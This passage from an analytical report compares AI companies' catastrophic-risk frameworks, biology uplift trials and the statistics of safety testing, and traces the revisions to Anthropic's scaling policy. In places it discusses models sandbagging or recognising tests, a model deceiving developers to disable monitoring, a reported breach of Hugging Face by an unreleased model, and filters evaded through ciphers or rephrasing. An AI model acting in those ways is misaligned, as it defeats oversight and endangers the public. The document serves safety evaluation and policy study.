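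The companies differ more on how much harm a weapon must be able to cause. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A model that helps novices make a poison capable of killing 100 people could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but probably not Anthropic's. Meta's lowest biological threshold concerns "medium-impact" weapons, which seems to fall between the two.

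The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Meta includes an outcome only if nobody could achieve it today, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. All three are fairly strict, because a company can't justify a new model by pointing to an equally dangerous recent one. This keeps risk from building up gradually, as it can with a moving baseline, at least when the company is deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic still allows itself to consider rivals' models later, when it decides whether to go ahead.

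That leaves the adverbs. Imagine that researchers test two models on novices who try to complete a difficult laboratory task (the figures are invented):

| | Succeed with 2021 tools | Succeed with the model | Extra successes among 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Model B | 0% | 3% | 0.6 |

Model A doubles the success rate, so most people would say that it helps "significantly" and "substantially". But the policy doesn't specify whether "significantly" refers to statistical significance. If it does, a company could dispute the result of a small trial, because a rise from 10% to 20% would not be statistically significant with 50 novices in each group, though it clearly would be with 500. A company could also argue that an attack has several other stages, and that doubling the success rate at this one contributes only modestly to the whole.

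Testing whether a model "uniquely" enables the task gives a different result. On a strict reading, only model B would meet this threshold, even though it would help fewer attackers, because nobody succeeded without it, whereas one novice in ten can do the task without model A. Meta mostly avoids this problem because its High threshold requires only a substantial contribution, so model A would need safeguards. But a company that used "uniquely" as its only test could release a model that greatly increased the number of successful attacks, as long as a few had been possible before.

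Google DeepMind's phrase, "additional expected harm", is closest to what a risk model calculates. Taken literally, it makes the threshold depend on the number of likely attackers as well as on what the AI model can do.

OpenAI's framework defines its tiers without numbers, although it describes them as quantifying a model's capabilities. The company sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a tier, then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

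Companies have legitimate reasons to avoid fixed scores. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because its most accurate tests kept changing, and it now acknowledges it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A test that looked demanding when the board approved it might be trivial by the time the model is ready. But without fixed scores, an outsider who reads the policy can't work out which results would hold back a release, and letting outsiders do so was the main purpose of writing the criterion down.

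### What do xAI's numbers measure?

xAI's limits are easy to apply. Anyone with the questions and access to the model can count the answers, and a result of 6% fails. What remains unclear is how a result of 4% makes a catastrophe unlikely.

The limit on restricted queries is a safeguard threshold, so it measures how reliably the model refuses and not how useful its answers would be. The meaning of 1 in 20 also depends on what the attacker does. Suppose an attack requires answers to ten separate questions, the model answers each with a probability of 5%, and every attempt is independent. An attacker who asks each question only once almost certainly fails:

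0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

An attacker who rephrases each question up to 60 times has a 95% chance of getting any particular answer (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and a reasonable chance of getting all ten:

0.954¹⁰ ≈ 62%

Real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse one question however the attacker words it and answer another every time, so the risk depends heavily on which questions make up the 5%. Answers about general laboratory hygiene may be harmless, but a much lower rate could still be too high if the questions are about the step at which most attackers fail. xAI can also block accounts that keep asking, which would make the limit safer than the second calculation suggests. The 5% limit doesn't account for which questions the model answers or for blocked accounts.

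The limit on dishonesty is harder to connect to a catastrophe, partly because companies disagree about what to measure for loss of control. Anthropic looks at how much people rely on an AI system and whether the system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Meta looks for failures in particular controls, such as its ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it afterwards, and doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow. OpenAI describes rising levels of autonomy and deception, but calls most of this work exploratory.

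xAI uses MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Researchers ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, for example by having it write on behalf of a company with something to hide, and compare the two answers. This is a sensible way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. But under xAI's limit, a model that lies in 49% of these situations is acceptable.

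That figure doesn't seem to be based on a risk model. An AI model could write misleading publicity whenever asked but never try to escape human control. Another could be honest in nearly every test but deceive its developers once, when it had the chance to disable their monitoring. A limit of 40% or 30% would be stricter, but it would still need evidence linking the score to harm, as does the 80% pass mark on the biology quiz.

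xAI uses a measurement that has little connection to harm, while the other companies describe the harm without specifying how to measure it. One advantage of xAI's approach is that critics can see exactly what they object to, whereas it is much harder to show that a word like "substantially" is too lenient.

### How do outsiders grade the frameworks?

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%.

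Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. Even the best company could therefore improve considerably by adopting what others already do, but no company's current practices would earn the remaining 48%. The companies most often lacked numerical limits on tolerable risk, capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and a systematic search for unidentified risks.

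The graders included Campos and Papadatos, who had earlier proposed a framework built on numerical limits, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with their approach. A company that thinks numerical risk estimates are too unreliable to use would lose marks for saying so. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy might behave more carefully than one with an excellent policy. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score applies to an older version. But the finding about numerical limits still holds for the newer documents, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta describe dangerous outcomes without stating what yearly probability they would accept.

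The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition found that only three of the seven companies it graded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. One reviewer found that even these companies usually left out the reasoning connecting a test to the risk it is supposed to measure.

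*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the policy, welcomes its clearer structure but makes a related complaint, that the policy generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The commentary concludes that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". Two companies could install the same filter, one after a week of testing and the other after six months, and both could report meeting the requirement.

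### Do the frameworks assume too much?

These criticisms all suggest ways to improve the frameworks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, makes the more basic argument that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A company that keeps building more capable models until it reaches a threshold is, in MIRI's view, relying on being able to handle whatever risks it then faces.

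For that plan to work, the company must have anticipated the right danger. It must notice the capability before the model does serious harm, possibly during training. It must then have safeguards that work against a model more capable than any it has studied, or be willing to stop. If each of these three conditions has an independent 90% chance of being met, the plan has about a 27% chance of failing (1 − 0.9³). Few people would accept that chance of failure in an aircraft. The 90% figure is invented, though, and a failed plan would not always end in catastrophe.

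Events in 2026 gave the objection some support. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, so the harm came before any decision about deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The company had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous.

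The companies' best reply is that they don't claim such confidence. OpenAI treats its capability test results as a lower bound, and it will act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it can't show otherwise. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, for example, that in August the company announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. It paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Only later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, did it conclude that the model met the threshold. A defender could fairly say that the company noticed a problem, slowed down and fixed part of it, and that nobody could have designed those fixes years earlier without a capable model to study.

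Anthropic says it can't guarantee the safety of very advanced models. It justifies continuing by arguing that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development, and the world might be less safe.

This answers the charge of overconfidence, but it also concedes much of MIRI's case. If a company can't be sure that its safeguards will work, the framework alone can no longer justify going ahead, and the company has to appeal to what its competitors would do. That may justify one company continuing, provided it is right about its rivals and its own influence on them, but it doesn't justify all of them continuing if they could be made to stop together. MIRI has to show that governments could bring about and enforce a halt, since a failed attempt might slow only the developers who were willing to comply. Anthropic's policy doesn't call for a halt, but it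 says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

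## Can tests show which side of the line a model is on?

Most of the evidence about what a model can do comes from evaluations. Suppose a biology model answers 20% of the questions on a virology test correctly, and its developer concludes that the model hasn't crossed the threshold for helping novices make a weapon. The developer is assuming that the test measures something that matters in a real attack, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the model didn't recognise the test and hold back, and that nobody can later give it tools that make it much more capable.

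A test that measures the wrong thing can exaggerate a danger or miss it. Tests also make a model look safer than it is when the prompting is poor, when the model deliberately performs below its ability, or when it is given new tools after testing.

### From a virology test to a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. The leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), while virologists answered 22.1% correctly on questions within their own specialities. The model's score alone does not show that a novice using it would do well in a laboratory.

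Novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices had no science background and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each worked either with AI or with only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, better than the experts.

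The laboratory results were much less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose results surprised the forecasters. The researchers brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

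Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result deserves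 less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

The third large study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), describes how Amazon tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants wrote plans with the model or with only a search engine. The next day, some of those who had worked without the model revised their plans with it. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

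| Study | Participants | What they did | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, registered outcome | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | Success 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled later | The same 153 | A typical laboratory task | Success 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
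| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology, material uplift for radiological weapons |

Amazon's study fixed its criterion in advance. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the improvement for radiological weapons met this standard. The company then changed the model's training and filters, repeated the test and found that the model no longer crossed the line.

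But the criterion counts a model as dangerous only if the improvement is statistically significant, so a smaller or noisier study makes the model more likely to pass. A cautious company would instead ask whether the study can rule out an improvement of 10%. Another of the study's criteria was too easy to meet. It required experts to rate at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, and all four kinds of weapon exceeded that, with between 19% and 69%. Nobody could carry out the plans, so the feasibility grades are experts' guesses.

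### Why did the novices fail?

A common explanation for the gap between results on a computer and results in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through hands-on work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits this explanation fairly well. If it's right, a threshold based on written tests will trigger too early, and novices' lack of laboratory skill will continue to protect the public for some time.

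*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis that draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, casts doubt on this. It concentrates on the DNA task, which starts with choosing the right pieces from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to make the DNA, so it looked as if the others had failed at the manual work.

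But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. So the success rate on the manual part, among people with a workable plan, was 12 of 29 (41%) rather than 12 of 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests. Still, some of the failures that seemed due to a lack of manual skill were due to a weakness in mid-2025 models, and that weakness has been shrinking.

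*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns against relying on inexperience at all, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. (Mak worked on both articles, so they are not fully independent.) The laboratory trial supports the paper on one point, because more than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, although this skill is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge.

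### Drawing out a model's full ability

Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model working by itself scored 49%, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed culture is an obvious thing to show an assistant. (People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.)

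This makes it hard to say which ability a threshold refers to. A trial with ordinary participants measures how much a model helps people like them, but an attacker may be more patient or have help from someone who is good at prompting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. METR (2026) points out that the laboratory trial covered only one kind of danger, novices doing work they otherwise couldn't, and that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to design and staff.

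A model's ability can also rise after the test. Ziosi and colleagues observe that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. Biology has many specialised programs, such as those for designing proteins, that people used to need training to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can already take the first steps in operating such programs, which could lower the expertise a user needs. A company that hosts its own model can repeat its tests whenever a powerful new tool appears, but nobody can do this for everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

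### Models that recognise a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently during the test than it does elsewhere. It might refuse a harmful request only because the request looks like part of a test. It might also do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging, in which case a low score would not show that the model lacks the ability.

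Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The limitations it lists include that such abilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Testers usually deal with a doubtful result by testing more, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. They can instead train the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps, or make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary work, though neither method gives certainty. Another reason to run laboratory trials with real novices is that they are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than multiple-choice questions are.

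### The zone of ambiguity

For a few years companies could avoid most of these problems by pointing out that their models failed even easy tests. By February 2026 Anthropic's models could "pass most tests we can run quickly and easily", so the company could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low. But the tests were easier than the real task, so passing them didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

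In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. The protections included filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger security for the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, part of the reason was the company's own trials, in which AI gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Some trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants, so their results could justify suspicion but hardly confirm it.

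Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial that might have settled the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because they were out of date when they arrived. By METR's count, companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of full-time work. A company usually has only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the quick tests correctly, and relying on the quick tests in between. METR says this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release and if a few months of extra risk are tolerable.

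The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports a consensus among companies that no single evaluation is likely to show whether a model has crossed the line. Combining several tests is of limited help, because the companies don't know which combination would be enough. They also haven't agreed how much uplift counts as "significant", and more tests can't resolve that disagreement.

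Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2026 with its next threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. (It had already treated CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, as crossed.) In June, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it decided "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, because it judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts a novel weapon would require. It kept the existing biological safeguards in place.

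The November tests of Mythos 5.2 produced mixed evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in that time without it. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which of its ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't crossed CB-2, but objects that nobody has said what number would have meant that it had. The objection is fair, because a company that finds 3 out of 10 reassuring should be able to say whether 5 would be too.

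### What a clean record proves

Many safety tests look for a rare failure, such as a filter that lets a dangerous request through. Suppose testers make n attempts to get past a filter, and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

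(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, a company can say only that the rate is below about 1%. To say that it is below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean trials. A computer that sends one request per second could run that many in 35 days. Human testers who spend ten minutes on each attempt would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n.

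Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often attackers try. If the filter's true failure rate is 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). So a clean test with 300 attempts gives hardly any assurance against an attacker who also makes 300.

Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that attackers' attempts resemble the testers'. Neither is true of real attackers. They learn from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt is better than their first. When one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate for everyone who has read about it may jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%. They also look for weaknesses that testers missed. For example, a filter might stop every request in ordinary language but miss any request written in a certain cipher. Testers who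 don't think of the cipher could record three million clean trials, even though an attacker using it would succeed every time.

The test can also break the assumption. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, and the filter treats each idea the same way however it is worded, the testers have effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26%. If the model behaved well because it recognised all 300 as tests, the clean record has a single cause and is almost no evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

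In practice, safeguards have sometimes been far weaker than any such limit. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with access to AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, even though they weren't skilled attackers. Their questions came from research benchmarks, and a model may be right to answer many such questions, so this isn't a failure rate for requests about weapons.

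### A rule for unsettled cases

When the tests don't show whether a model has crossed the threshold, a company still has to decide whether to apply safeguards. It can do so by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let p now be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, c the loss from applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and m the loss from failing to apply them to a model that does.

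If the company applies the safeguards, it makes a mistake only when the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. If it doesn't apply them, the expected cost is p × m. Safeguards are the better choice when:

p × m > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to:

p > c ÷ (c + m)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards (c = 1 and m = 50), the company should use safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. It can leave them off only if it is about 98% sure that the model isn't dangerous.

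Few of the biology studies could provide that much assurance. So few people finished the laboratory tasks that Hong and colleagues put their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at only 36%. Suppose that a doubling is what the threshold forbids, and that before the trial a company thought it 20% likely that its model had this effect. A result that isn't significant would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. By Bayes' rule, the probability after such a result is:

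(0.2 × 0.64) ÷ (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 14%

This is well above 2%, so the company should keep its safeguards. To bring the probability down to 2%, the trial would have needed about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The 20% is invented, and the calculation uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant. Taking into account the slightly lower success rate in the AI group would reduce the probability somewhat further. The trial was still useful, because it lowered the probability and gave a baseline for later trials, but it doesn't prove that the models of 2025 were safe without safeguards.

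Under the rule, the same evidence can also justify one response but not another. Filters that inconvenience a few biologists do little harm, and Anthropic found that it could put its protections of May 2025 in place at reasonable cost. Withholding a model altogether is a far greater loss. If c is 25 instead of 1, and m is still 50, the probability that the model is dangerous has to exceed 25 ÷ 75, or 33%, to justify withholding it. A company that is 10% sure a model is dangerous should then install filters but needn't withhold it, provided that the filters work. If the filters would prevent only half of the harm, m for them falls to 25, and the company should install them when the probability exceeds about 4%.

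The numbers this rule needs are all open to dispute. A developer that profits from a release has a motive to set m too low compared with c. As with ALARP, m must also be finite, because an infinite m would reduce the threshold to zero. The probability is the hardest number to supply. When a company judges "with some uncertainty" that a model is below the line, it could mean a 1% or a 30% chance that the model has crossed it, and a 2% threshold would lead to opposite decisions in those two cases. If the company published even a rough probability, outsiders could see which it meant.

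### Safety margins and what they cost

Few people want to estimate probabilities every time a model is ready. A company can instead set a safety margin in advance, by deciding to act at a score some way below the one at which it thinks danger begins.

The decision rule can give the size of the margin. Say that experts' best guess is that danger begins at 80% on some test, but that they are unsure, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that scores 80% then has an even chance of being dangerous. A model that scores 59% has about a 2% chance, because 59 is roughly two standard deviations below 80. These numbers are invented, but they show how the line moves:

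| Cost of a miss, compared with needless safeguards | Act when the probability of danger exceeds | Score at which to act (uncertainty of 10 points) | Score at which to act (uncertainty of 5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 times | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| 50 times | 2% | 59% | 70% |

A more precise test therefore has commercial value. If researchers halve the uncertainty, a company that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm can release models without extra safeguards if they score up to 70%, rather than 59%. The margin also has to cover whatever the test left out. If better prompting and new tools could add ten points to a model's score after release, the company should lower its cutoff by another ten points.

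The Frontier Model Forum notes that in frameworks with several levels, protective steps begin well before the risk becomes intolerable. Companies can also leave a margin of time. METR recommends that they build and try out safeguards before any test shows they need them, because recent filters for biological and chemical weapons probably took months to develop. Early use also lets engineers reduce false alarms while the stakes are still fairly low.

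False alarms are the main drawback, and they affect people with good reasons to ask about pathogens. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the safeguards cautious and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist could trigger them far more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

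If the new filters stop dangerous requests as reliably as the old ones did, the change was a clear improvement. It also strengthens the case for acting early, because less burdensome safeguards lower c and so are worthwhile at a lower probability. If the new filters let through some dangerous requests that the old ones stopped, the company has given up part of its safety margin to make the model more useful. That may still be the right choice, but the drop in blocked requests can't show which happened. Testers would have to measure how many dangerous requests each version lets through, and they would again need a very large number of trials for the rarest and worst requests.

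Once models score close to 100% on every quick test, the tests leave no room for a margin. The company can then either treat every new model as dangerous until a slower study suggests otherwise or look for a harder test.

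## What happened when a company bound itself to thresholds?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, having never had to stop because of it. The period in between is the longest trial so far of a company binding itself to thresholds, and people who followed it closely disagree about what went wrong.

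### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would require. Its central promise, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

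Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The company would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any new model at least as capable as the one it couldn't secure. If it couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

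Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy long before it changed its commitment to pause. In October 2024 it dropped a requirement that its tests include a fixed safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in effective training computation, because it couldn't measure the margin reliably. It also doubled the time allowed between rounds of testing to six months. Anthropic admitted that under the old rules it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

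Then, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who could access the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic's reason was that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. That's plausible, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time later that month, and a company's judgement about its own standard deserves the least trust just before the company has to meet it.

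### What version 3.0 changed

In early 2026, Anthropic had the most trouble with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

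Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, and AI R&D-4 was gone. Anthropic kept only the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, which concerned a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company had estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold and improvements after training another 3-fold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of progress in one year would therefore mean an increase of about 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. After the merger, a model could replace every junior researcher without crossing a threshold, as long as the rate of progress didn't double.

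| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, then withdraw the model or pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Model can replace a junior researcher | Written case that the risk is acceptable | No separate threshold |
| AI progress doubles | Written case expected, plus security against theft by states | Security research, logging of development work, outside review of the risk report |
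| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own requirement | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models that need them | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems the company relies on | Partly covered by AI R&D-4 | New category, with a promise to report on the risk |

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't explain why it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. They also stress that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

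Version 3.0 added a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet but grades itself on. For example, by January 2027 it aimed to build an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. The goal is much more specific than "ASL-4" was, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and graded the result.

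In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models capable enough to cross the merged research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

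Four smaller revisions had followed by July. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where it hasn't promised to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 rewrote the research threshold again, so that a model able to replace the company's whole research staff would also cross it.

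Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The May version lowered the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19, but required the model to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording fitted the danger better. In June, it placed Claude Mythos 5 below the new threshold. The model might have crossed the February threshold if judged only by how much it could help well-resourced attackers, though it is less clear whether it could have helped with weapons that severe.

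### What worked, and what didn't

Anthropic says the promise clearly strengthened its safeguards against misuse. The company had to meet ASL-3, so it developed increasingly accurate filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that copied the idea. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such policies.

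Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says the promise helped by making coordination easier. Reliable filters need work from engineers who run the product, staff who deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked, and partners who sell the model on other platforms, all of whom have other priorities. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, one officer could follow decisions across all these groups and object when someone endangered the goal.

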